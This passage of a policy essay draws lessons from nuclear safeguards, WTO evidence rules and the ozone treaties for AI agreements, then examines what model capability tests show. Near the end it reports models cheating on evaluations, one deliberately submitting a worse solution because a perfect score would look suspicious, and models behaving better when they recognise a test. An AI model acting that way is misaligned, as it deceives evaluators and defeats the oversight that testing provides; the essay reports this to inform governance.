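The 90 per cent figure covers only the checking of accounts. Nobody has found a satisfactory way to calculate how much cameras and seals add, so the true chance of catching a diversion at a given plant is unknown. The Office of Technology Assessment, then a research arm of the US Congress, pointed out in 1995 that critics who consider only the accounts underrate the system.

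The IAEA also limits the chance of a false alarm, usually to about 1 per cent for each statistical test. At that rate, 500 compliant facilities, each tested once a year, would set off about five false alarms a year. Inspectors follow these up before anyone accuses a government of a violation.

### How many items to check

Suppose a store holds N sealed containers, and a government has emptied d of them and refilled them with something harmless. Inspectors open n containers at random. They leave a fraction 1 − n/N unopened, which is also their chance of missing any particular false container. Their chance of missing all d is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. If β is the chance of a miss they are willing to accept, they can set the two equal and solve for n:

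**n = N(1 − β^(1/d))**

Suppose there are 1,000 containers and inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of detection, so that β, the chance of missing a diversion, is 0.1. They must open about 45 containers if 50 are false, about 369 if only 5 are, and 900 if the government needed to empty only one.

Inspectors calculate d by dividing the significant quantity by the amount in an average container and rounding up. A government that wants 8 kg of plutonium must empty 50 containers that hold 160 grams each, but only 5 that hold 1.6 kg. The calculation thus depends on how large a theft the IAEA has decided to look for. If the IAEA cut the significant quantity to 1 kg, roughly what Cochran's group wants, a government with 160-gram containers would need to empty only seven, and the sample would rise from about 45 containers to about 280.

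Geist gives the example of a power reactor with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched fuel. A state would have to replace 15 of them with dummies to obtain 75 kg. Inspectors test five assemblies for a 50 per cent chance of detecting the substitution. By the same formula, they would have to test 15 for a 90 per cent chance.

The formula is a close approximation. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* finds that, in cases that matter to inspectors, it never gives a sample more than three items larger than necessary. A more serious weakness, which *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines, is the assumption that every item holds the same amount of material. A government diverting material would sensibly empty the fullest containers first. It would then need fewer containers than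 calculated, so inspectors would check too few.

Counting works less well where the material flows through pipes. A reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel and extracts the plutonium, and every measurement of liquid or powder has some error. Used fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium, so a plant that handles 80 tonnes a year separates about 800 kg. Cochran puts the normal discrepancy in the accounts at 0.5 to 1 per cent of that, or 4 to 8 kg. The upper figure is one significant quantity. At a plant ten times larger, the discrepancy would be 40 to 80 kg. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that conventional accounting could reliably reveal the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium a year from a plant as large as the one Japan was then building at Rokkasho.

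By 1983, the IAEA had raised the amount it aimed to detect to as many as five significant quantities at a few plants that handled low-enriched uranium. It argued that setting a target nobody could meet would be unreasonable. A state would still have to enrich the diverted uranium or put it in a reactor, which would give inspectors another chance to notice. But the target at those plants was now based on the precision of the instruments rather than the amount of material needed for a bomb.

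### Iraq and North Korea

N, the number of items in the store, comes from the host government's declaration. The IAEA acknowledged in 1983 that its inspectors had no right to search a country for anything the government had left out. It thought this should not worry people too much, partly because national intelligence services would probably notice any significant secret facility.

Iraq had joined the NPT and declared a nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Thorne (1992), who served on the team the IAEA sent in after the 1991 Gulf War, writes that before the war the agency knew only what it had learned from inspecting the centre's facilities twice a year. Another participant recalls, in an account published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, that Iraqi escorts took inspectors to only two or three facilities there. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high, built to protect the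 site from air attack, hid what lay behind them.

The accounts for the declared material balanced while Iraq was running a weapons programme, some of it in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha itself. After the war the IAEA found nuclear activities at thirty sites, only one of which Iraq had declared, according to the Washington Institute. Iraq's enrichment programme was expected to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s, according to a former inspector's assessment on exportcontrols.info.

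Even after its defeat, Iraq at first declared little beyond what the IAEA already knew about. The Federation of American Scientists describes how Iraqis buried enrichment equipment, dug it up and drove it from site to site. When guards stopped inspectors at the front gate of a military camp, the inspectors photographed a convoy leaving by the back, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

A larger sample or a tighter timeliness goal would have made no difference in Iraq, because inspectors were checking the wrong list very carefully.

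In North Korea a year later, inspectors caught a false declaration using evidence from a site the government had shown them. In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had extracted plutonium from used fuel just once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples at the extraction plant, including wipes from its equipment. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, slowly turns into another element, americium. Its half-life is about 14 years, so about 5 per cent changes in the first year. Extraction removes any americium that has built up, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the extraction took place. The North Korean samples had several different ages, which meant that the plant had extracted plutonium several times.

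The samples did not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, so in February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites it suspected of holding waste from the earlier work. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it was leaving the NPT. It tested a bomb in 2006. The Office of Technology Assessment noted, as an advantage of an international inspectorate, that American officials would almost certainly never have been allowed into the plant. But finding the false declaration within months was of limited use, because no response ever got North Korea to account for the missing plutonium.

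### From counting material to judging a state

In March 1995 the IAEA's board restated the purpose of inspections as verifying "the correctness and completeness of States' declarations" (quoted in IAEA 2013). A declaration is correct if everything on the list is where the government says it is, and complete if the government has left nothing out. Iraq's declarations had been correct but incomplete. In another recollection from PNNL, a statistician who took part in 15 inspections in Iraq says that North Korea and South Africa also shaped the change. South Africa had built and dismantled bombs before it joined the NPT, so inspectors had to reconstruct years of past production to check whether it had declared all its uranium.

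In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol, which states can choose to accept on top of their basic agreement. A state that accepts it must report much more, including its uranium mines, nuclear fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there.

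According to an article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*, inspectors with such powers in 1991 would have prevented most of the secret work in the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is plausible, since they already had access to the site. It is less clear that they would have found the other 29 sites, because inspectors can use a right to visit only if they know where to go. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an Iranian opposition group publicly revealed Iran's secret programme in 2002. The IAEA depends heavily on such tips and on intelligence from its members.

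For each state, the IAEA now identifies the plausible ways to acquire a significant quantity, such as diverting used fuel and processing it at a secret plant, and plans its inspections around them. If a state has both agreements in force and the agency finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. The agency can then inspect some of the state's facilities less intensively, because diverted material would still have to be processed at secret plants, and it has found no sign of any.

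In 2024, 182 states had agreements covering all their nuclear material, and 137 of those also had an additional protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 75 of the 137, the IAEA drew its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

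The broader conclusion has no equivalent of the 90 per cent, because nobody can state the probability that officials have missed a secret plant. They weigh satellite images, trade records, inspection results and information from other governments, and decide whether anything worries them. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that looking for undeclared facilities probably mattered more than making the accounts at declared ones more precise, and after Iraq it is hard to disagree. It also warned that if checks at declared plants became lax, states would divert material from those instead. The IAEA therefore still needs its numbers for declared plants, although checking those plants is the easier part of its job.

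### Nuclear supply on conditions

States also accepted inspection because exporters of reactors and fuel demanded it. Early exporters usually required inspection only of what they had sold and of any plutonium or uranium made with it. A buyer could run an American reactor under inspection and build an uninspected one of its own next door. By the early 1980s four countries outside the NPT had both inspected and uninspected plants: India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa.

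The United States tightened its terms for nuclear exports in 1978. Under section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act, a country that wants American reactors or fuel must first sign a cooperation agreement, or "123 agreement", that meets nine nonproliferation criteria. Unless it is one of the five recognised nuclear powers, the partner must keep all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA inspection. It must promise not to use American supplies for explosives or any military purpose, and must get American consent before enriching or reprocessing supplied material or passing on any supplies. If it tests a bomb or breaks its inspection agreement, the United States can demand the return of what it supplied.

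One criterion requires "adequate physical security", which is as vague as anything in the Paris Declaration. Most of the others describe facts an outsider could check, such as whether an agreement is in force or whether a bomb has gone off.

Under the law, an agreement that meets all nine criteria takes effect unless Congress votes to stop it. The president can exempt a partner from a criterion it does not meet, but the agreement then takes effect only if Congress votes to approve it.

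A condition on sales works only if competing sellers impose it too. In 1983 the IAEA worried that exporters short of orders would relax their conditions to win business. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, exists to prevent this. It was formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Many importing countries objected that the group's early guidelines went beyond the NPT without their consent. In 1992 the group agreed on a stricter condition, the full-scope rule, under which members would sell reactors and fuel only to states that had all their nuclear activities under IAEA inspection. The five recognised nuclear powers were again exempt.

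India did not qualify. It had never joined the NPT, and in 1998 it tested more bombs. But the George W. Bush administration wanted India as a strategic partner, and in 2005 the two governments agreed to pursue civil nuclear trade. India offered to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, sign an additional protocol and continue a voluntary pause in testing. The other eight reactors and the weapons programme would stay closed to inspectors. Congress authorised an exemption in 2006. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, waived its rule for India after Washington pressed reluctant members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand.

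Supporters argued that inspecting 14 reactors was better than inspecting fewer, and that India had not spread nuclear technology to others. Critics replied that exporters had created the group because of India, and that other states had given up nuclear weapons to get the same trade. The critics seem right about the rule, whatever one thinks of the bargain. The members waived it although nobody disputed its requirements and nobody claimed that India met them.

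The rule's precision still had some value. With a vaguer condition, such as "adequate inspection", Washington could simply have announced that India complied. Because the rule was clear, the administration needed votes in Congress and the consent of 45 governments, and India had to make concessions to get them.

### What carries over to AI

AI negotiators could borrow the IAEA's method, which is to decide how large a violation matters, how quickly inspectors need to find it and what chance of missing it is acceptable, and then work out how many checks that takes. The sampling formula applies to anything inspectors can list and count, so it would work for 1,000 declared AI chips as well as for 1,000 containers, provided somebody had decided how many missing chips would matter. The technical advisers of 1977 also showed that inspectors can start with provisional numbers before everyone agrees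 on the right ones.

However, no government or company has an agreed unit of dangerous AI capability equivalent to the 8 kg of plutonium. Without one, neither d nor n in the formula can be calculated. Compute, the most obvious candidate, measures what went into a model, not what the model can do. A given bomb design needs a physical minimum of plutonium, so a figure from 1967 can still be useful, but the compute needed for a given ability falls as developers improve their methods. Wasil and colleagues conclude from their study of security agreements that any AI agreement would have to adapt quickly to technical change. The IAEA has kept the 8 kg figure for almost half a century despite Cochran's objections, which suggests that a number can be hard to revise once states have built their inspections around it.

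Material accounting also relies on the fact that taking a kilogram of plutonium leaves the store a kilogram short. Someone who copies a model's files leaves the originals in place, so an inspector who counts them finds nothing missing. Conversion time is also harder to apply to AI, because for some kinds of misuse, a person who has obtained a capable model has little left to build.

An AI agreement that relied on reporting would have the same weakness that Iraq exposed in the nuclear regime. Wan and colleagues expect that reporting duties would be easier to apply to frontier models than deep access to systems and training data. They are probably right about what states would accept, but Iraq was also under a reporting regime. If inspectors see only the models that a company or government has chosen to report, they will not see a stronger model kept for internal use, just as inspectors in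 Iraq did not see the buildings behind the banks at Tuwaitha.

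## How much evidence of danger should be needed before states bind themselves?

The IAEA's advisers could argue about how many kilograms of plutonium make a bomb because they all knew that plutonium could make one. By contrast, some governments doubt that frontier models could cause a catastrophe at all, so AI negotiators first have to settle how much evidence of danger would justify an agreement.

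"Sufficient evidence" mixes two rules. An *evidence standard* is an agreed rule on what kind and amount of evidence is enough for a decision. The *burden of proof* determines who must produce that evidence, and therefore what happens while it is missing. Suppose two countries both require 95 per cent confidence. In the first, a company may release a model unless the regulator is 95 per cent confident that it is dangerous. In the second, the company must wait until it can show with 95 per cent confidence that the model is safe. An untested model could go on sale in the first country but not in the second.

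### The cost of each mistake

Whatever rule states choose, they can make two mistakes.

| | The model is dangerous | The model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **States allow it** | They suffer the harm, H | No loss |
| **States restrict it** | No loss | They give up the benefits, B |

Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous. Allowing it has an expected cost of pH, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

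**p > B / (B + H)**

Suppose a six-month delay would cost $10 billion in lost benefits if the model is safe, while release would do $990 billion of damage if it is dangerous. The break-even chance of danger is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. A government that puts the chance at 2 per cent should order the delay, even though it will probably prove unnecessary. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the break-even chance is 50 per cent. Criminal courts require a much higher probability of guilt because they treat convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one. If it is ten times as bad, the break-even chance of guilt is 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

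A test can move p across the line. Suppose the government starts with p at 2 per cent, and the test flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. A model that passes has a 0.45 per cent chance of being dangerous, so the government should allow it. A model that fails has a 14 per cent chance, so the government should hold it back, although it is still probably safe. Now suppose that some models recognise the test and behave better during it, so the test flags only half of the dangerous ones. A model that passes then has a 1.1 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is just above the line, so a pass no longer justifies release.

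The restriction also has to work. If one country delays its model while a rival releases an equivalent one, the delay might prevent only a tenth of the damage. The break-even chance then rises to 10/(10 + 99), or about 9 per cent. A government could therefore reasonably refuse to act alone on evidence that would justify acting together with its rivals. This is a good argument for joint commitments, but it means a government cannot say how much evidence is enough without knowing who else will be bound.

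Governments will not agree on H and B either. An American official might count a lost lead over China as part of B. Someone who fears human extinction will set H so high that the break-even chance is close to zero, so almost any speculation would justify a ban. A workable standard needs to exclude pure speculation, and trade lawyers have been trying to write such a standard since the 1990s.

### "Sufficient scientific evidence" in trade law

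Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) worried that governments would protect their farmers from foreign competition and call it a health measure. The *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (1994), which covers food safety and animal and plant health, therefore forbids governments to maintain a restriction "without sufficient scientific evidence" (Article 2.2) and requires them to base it on an assessment of the risk (Article 5.1).

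Article 5.7 makes an exception when the evidence is insufficient. A government may then impose a provisional restriction based on what it does know, but it must look for the missing information and review the restriction "within a reasonable period of time". Prevost (2005) gives the example of foreign insects found in a harbour, where officials act before anyone has inspected samples from the shipment.

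The agreement lets each country choose how much risk it will tolerate. In the formula, a country can set its own H and B but has to show some evidence for p.

The best-known dispute was about beef. In the 1980s the European Communities (EC), later part of the European Union, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained, and the WTO's highest tribunal, the Appellate Body, ruled in January 1998.

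The tribunal held that the complaining countries bore the initial burden of proof. The EC had to respond only once they had presented a case strong enough to win if nobody answered it. The tribunal refused to set a minimum size of risk. A government may act on a very small risk, but not on the "theoretical uncertainty" that always remains because science cannot prove a substance perfectly safe. The restriction needs a "rational relationship" to the risk assessment, and the government may rely on a minority of scientists if they are qualified and respected. The EC also invoked the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that governments may act against serious harm before the science is certain, but the tribunal held that this could not replace a risk assessment.

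The EC lost because its evidence was too general. Its studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer, but they had not examined the residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert, Dr Lucier, estimated that such meat would give breast cancer to one woman in a million. The tribunal calculated in a footnote that this could mean up to 371 people in the EU (it used the whole population, including men, so about half that number would be more accurate). But the estimate did not come from Lucier's own research on residues, and the tribunal held that it could not outweigh studies that had examined them.

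The EC had also argued that farmers might misuse the hormones. The tribunal agreed that misuse counts, because governments may consider "risk in human societies as they actually exist". The EC lost this point too, since it had never assessed how likely misuse was.

The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated meat after losing the WTO dispute. It commissioned a new assessment and then banned one hormone permanently and five provisionally, according to TheCattleSite's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat*. The United States and Canada kept up trade sanctions. In 2008 the Appellate Body rejected neither the ban nor the sanctions, as ASIL's *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again* explains. The EC said the ruling allowed for genuine uncertainty where new evidence casts doubt on earlier risk assessments, according to a WTO news item (2008).

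In 2003 the Appellate Body applied the same articles to Japan's restrictions on American apples, which were meant to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. Japan refused apples from any orchard with the disease in it or within 500 metres of it, and required three inspections of each exporting orchard a year. The experts in the case thought it unlikely that ripe, healthy-looking apples would carry the bacteria, and nobody had shown by experiment that the disease could pass from an imported apple to a Japanese tree. The Appellate Body upheld a finding that the restrictions were "clearly disproportionate" to a negligible risk and so lacked sufficient evidence. Japan replied that diseased apples might slip through by mistake. The Appellate Body answered that whoever asserts a fact must prove it, and Japan had not proved that this would happen.

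Japan fell back on Article 5.7, arguing that two centuries of study had left some questions about fire blight open. The tribunal held that uncertainty differs from insufficient evidence. Evidence is insufficient when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, and the evidence on fire blight did allow one. Evidence could still be insufficient where scientists had done a great deal of research without reliable results.

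An AI agreement could use that definition almost unchanged, since it depends on whether anyone can yet do a proper risk assessment, which is easier to answer than whether a model is dangerous. The demand for specific evidence would be harder to transfer. By analogy with the hormone studies, research showing that frontier models in general can help criminals would not justify restricting a particular model. Somebody would have to test that model, and its developer might release a successor before the tests were finished.

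Another problem arises when a state takes a provisional measure and then does no research. Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, argues that the violation is the failure to do research, not the measure itself, so the remedy should be to do the research. By this reasoning, a government that paused AI development but neglected safety research would have to do the research, but would not have to lift the pause.

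The larger problem is that the WTO agreement guards against excessive restrictions but not against lax ones. A country that bans safe meat can lose a case, but a country that allows dangerous meat at home does not violate the agreement, which sets no minimum level of protection. That is acceptable for beef because importing countries can protect themselves at the border, but border inspections would do little against an AI model that attackers can use from anywhere.

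### The ozone treaties

Governments took a different course with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them up, releasing chlorine that destroys the ozone shielding people from ultraviolet light. The theory was plausible, but the forecasts kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated an eventual ozone loss of about 16 per cent in 1979 and only 2 to 4 per cent in 1984.

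Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, while the official estimate was falling. It committed them to research, monitoring and sharing information, but not to any cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica, which existing models had not predicted.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while researchers were still flying aircraft over Antarctica to find out whether chlorine had caused the ozone hole. The protocol froze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then reduced it by 20 per cent from 1993 and by 50 per cent from 1998. Two weeks after the signing, the researchers announced that chlorine had very probably caused the hole.

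The negotiators could accept cuts before the science was settled partly because they had planned for being wrong. From 1990, expert panels had to reassess the science, technology and economics at least every four years. A two-thirds majority of members, together representing at least half of consumption, could change the size of the cuts, and the change bound those who had voted against it. Members used this procedure to agree in 1990 on a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996.

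The 50 per cent cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the members, accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise in light of the expert assessments. Governments in Montreal therefore acted on incomplete evidence and put the burden of proof on anyone who later wanted to relax the rule.

This approach made sense because CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades. States could not quickly undo the damage from waiting, but a factory could resume production if the theory turned out to be wrong. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and substitutes were within reach. The treaty also limited a substance measured in tonnes. AI has no such unit, and an assessment every four years would be far too slow for it. But governments could still follow the same sequence by requiring reporting and research first and cuts later, with a fixed date for review.

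### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second and latest edition of a scientific review that governments commissioned in 2023, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious damage. The review itself illustrates the delay, since it came out in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025.

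The review also finds that the evidence is robust for AI-generated media and weaknesses in cybersecurity, but that the evidence for dangers that depend on future capabilities comes largely from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. In the WTO's terms, a government could base a lasting rule against AI-assisted hacking on a risk assessment, but would probably have to treat a rule against loss of control as provisional.

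People who want evidence first have good reasons. A rule written for the wrong danger costs money and can make governments feel protected when they are not. Delaying a model can also harm people if it would have sped up medical research. States that can restrict each other's technology on suspicion will be tempted to use that power for commercial advantage, which is why the WTO agreement exists. Tying a treaty to a current forecast is also risky. In the ozone case, a treaty tied to the 1979 estimate would have looked excessive by 1984, and one tied to the 1984 estimate would have been too weak.

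In practice, requiring evidence of danger tends to favour delay. Developers hold most of the relevant information and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, have incentives to keep it proprietary. If development continues until someone else proves danger, a company that examines its own model less closely has less to disclose. The most convincing evidence of a catastrophic risk would be a catastrophe, and Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, think that technology leaders' warnings already make urgent legal efforts necessary, without waiting for a crisis.

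A vague condition makes delay even easier. In the mid-1970s DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone. It did not define reputable evidence, so for more than a decade DuPont itself judged whether the condition had been met. In early 1988, after the Montreal Protocol, three US senators asked the company to keep its promise, and its chairman replied that the science did not yet call for dramatic reductions. Later that month a panel led by NASA reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out the chemicals. The evidence did eventually persuade the company to act, though by then it was also developing substitutes.

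The dilemma is less severe if states require different amounts of evidence for different duties. In the earlier example, a 1 per cent chance of danger justified a six-month delay. Suppose that a duty to test the model and report the results costs $10 million and prevents only 1 per cent of the damage. That duty would pay for itself at a chance of about 0.1 per cent. Duties that produce evidence are usually cheap, so states can justify them on little evidence and use what they learn to help decide about the expensive ones. Waiting for more evidence is therefore easier to justify for a long ban than for a duty to test.

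### Which way should the default run?

Low-burden duties do not settle what happens to a model when its test results are missing or ambiguous. Development could continue by default, as under the July request from AI companies' staff, or stop by default, as under the OpenAI co-founders' proposal. The default for new medicines is already to stop, since companies cannot sell them until regulators accept their trial results.

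The choice affects who investigates. Under a "continue" default, regulators have to find the danger, usually with less access than the company has. A "stop" default gives the company a reason to produce evidence, because it cannot proceed without any. The company also has a reason to choose easy tests, so a "stop" default works only if someone else approves the tests. Opponents can abuse this default by asking for ever more proof, much as a state that dislikes a treaty can always ask for more inspections. The WTO's tribunal dealt with a similar problem when it excluded theoretical uncertainty, and an AI agreement with a "stop" default would need a similar limit.

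Some companies have already taken a middle course between waiting for proof of danger and withholding a model. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. This was a sensible response to missing evidence if the safeguards were good enough, but the companies largely judged that for themselves.

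One way to choose the default is to use the formula to work out what a government should do if it had to decide with no further information. If the starting chance is 2 per cent and the break-even point is 1 per cent, it should restrict the model, so the company should have to produce the evidence that would change the decision. For a small model with a starting chance of 0.01 per cent, the regulator should have to produce the evidence for restricting it. A treaty could therefore use both defaults, restricting models above a capability threshold and allowing those below it. States would still have to agree on the threshold, and they would have to do so when evidence is scarcest.

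### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known proposal for a "stop" default is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The one-sentence statement, reproduced in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and firm public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

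The Statement is clearer than most diplomatic texts about the burden of proof, since it specifies what happens until that burden is met. It is much less clear about how much evidence is needed to meet it.

The signatories ask for consensus that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, which is a stronger claim than that it *can* be. Even if researchers found a reliable method of control, they would also have to expect every developer to use that method. That depends on competition, law and how governments behave, and computer scientists have no special expertise in those areas.

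Nobody has specified whose opinion counts or how much disagreement a "broad" consensus allows. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Asked about AI that outperforms humans at every task, 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, so at most 62 per cent put the chance lower. If consensus meant that nine researchers in ten put it below 1 per cent, the field was far from consensus. If a simple majority below 10 per cent were enough, the condition may already have been met in 2023, which the signatories surely did not intend.

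A named body would have to make the judgement. The International AI Safety Report has an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations, but it lists one from China and none from the United States. The report also makes no policy recommendations. The UN's scientific panel is another candidate. Either could report how far experts agree, but states would still have to decide in advance how much agreement is enough to lift the ban.

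Getting the evidence is the hardest part, because the ban would prevent anyone from building the system whose safety is in question. Scientists would have to reason from weaker models and from theory. Drug researchers similarly test on animals first, but they then run small human trials, and it is not obvious what a small trial of superintelligence would be. Scher and colleagues expect much harder control problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability. If they are right, good results from weaker models may never be enough, and a conditional ban would in practice be permanent. Some signatories might accept that, but a government that signed believing the ban was temporary might not.

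States would also need to know what the ban covers. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reproduces the Statement's working definition, AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". An inspector can confirm that a system meets this definition only after somebody has built it, so the ban would have to apply earlier, to some measurable step in development. Scher and colleagues, for example, would limit training compute and set the limit low because nobody knows where the danger begins.

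The same post reports polling in which 64 per cent agreed with the Statement and 5 per cent backed the status quo. That is evidence of public support for imposing the ban. To judge whether the public supported lifting it, somebody would have to choose which countries' publics to ask, and a government that wanted to go ahead could point to support from its own.

The gaps do not make the "stop" default wrong. If the harm could be extinction, the consequences of being wrong support a demanding test, and a group trying to unite 50,000 people behind one sentence had good reason to leave out the details. Negotiators could fill some of the gaps by borrowing from the Montreal Protocol. They could name the expert panel, have it report every six months, and state beforehand what majority of governments must accept its findings before the ban is lifted.

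## What can tests and incidents show about an AI model's risks?

Experts on such a panel would have five kinds of evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability tests** | The model can do at least this much | What it could do with better instructions, better tools or more compute |
| **Trials with people** | Access to the model makes a particular group better at a stand-in task | How much it would help a determined criminal with the real task |
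| **Behaviour tests** | The model does this in situations like the ones the testers wrote | Whether it does the same when nothing suggests a test |
| **Examination of a model's internals** | The model represents some idea, and sometimes that the idea affects its behaviour | Anything nobody looked for |
| **Incidents** | This failure can happen on real systems | How often it happens, and whether other models would do it |

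Danger, like cheating on a treaty, is easier to prove than to rule out.

### Why a capability test gives a lower bound

When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little computing time. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. A run can't lose steps it has completed, so a tester who stopped these runs at 10 million tokens would have recorded the same score or a lower one.

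Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt independently succeeds 30 per cent of the time, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The lower bound holds only if the model did the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of models that did something else. When the non-profit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same set-up. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos describes a model that obtained the right answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Testers therefore have to check what the model did as well as its score.

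### The Zero Energy test

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates the systems of an invented company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no weak route planted for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models can discover a route for themselves. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The work took five months.

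AISI published the results on 1 December. The models had no human help, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, it reported in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, that the model could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. This matches AISI's results, in which Sol failed every attempt. But by mid-November, a successor was succeeding every time. An official who still relied on the July finding would have badly underestimated what OpenAI's models could do, even though the finding was still true of Sol.

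The security company Irregular found a similar jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy tasks and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones, though neither model solved any tasks in the top category.

An agreement that relied on test results would therefore need to set an expiry date for each one and record the exact model, tools and budget behind it. It would also need a steady supply of new tests. Zero Energy took five months to build, and in its first round of testing both Astra models solved it in every completed run. Testers can still use it to compare future models on time and cost, but not to measure how much further their abilities go. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI calls the result "a floor,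 not a ceiling". AISI also thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

A configuration mistake made the test easier than AISI intended by giving the models extra access to internal systems at the start. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The result is therefore a lower bound on what the models can do from inside a network, and is weaker evidence of whether they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

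Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security staff watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most company networks. The models might have done worse against defenders who could respond. Switching off the safeguards was the right choice for a capability test, because safeguards offer little protection if somebody steals a model's files or a rival releases an equivalent without them. In 2025 open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months on AISI's internal evaluations. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI warns against using this trend to predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps.

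OpenAI used two evidence standards for the same danger within a few months. Its highest cyber rating, "Critical", applies to a model that can, among other things, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI announced it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached this level, and stepped up testing of its safeguards on that basis. By November it had concluded that both Astra models met the threshold, and AISI regards Zero Energy as support for that rating. The first standard is much easier to satisfy, and it gave OpenAI a reason to act before anyone had proof.

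### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

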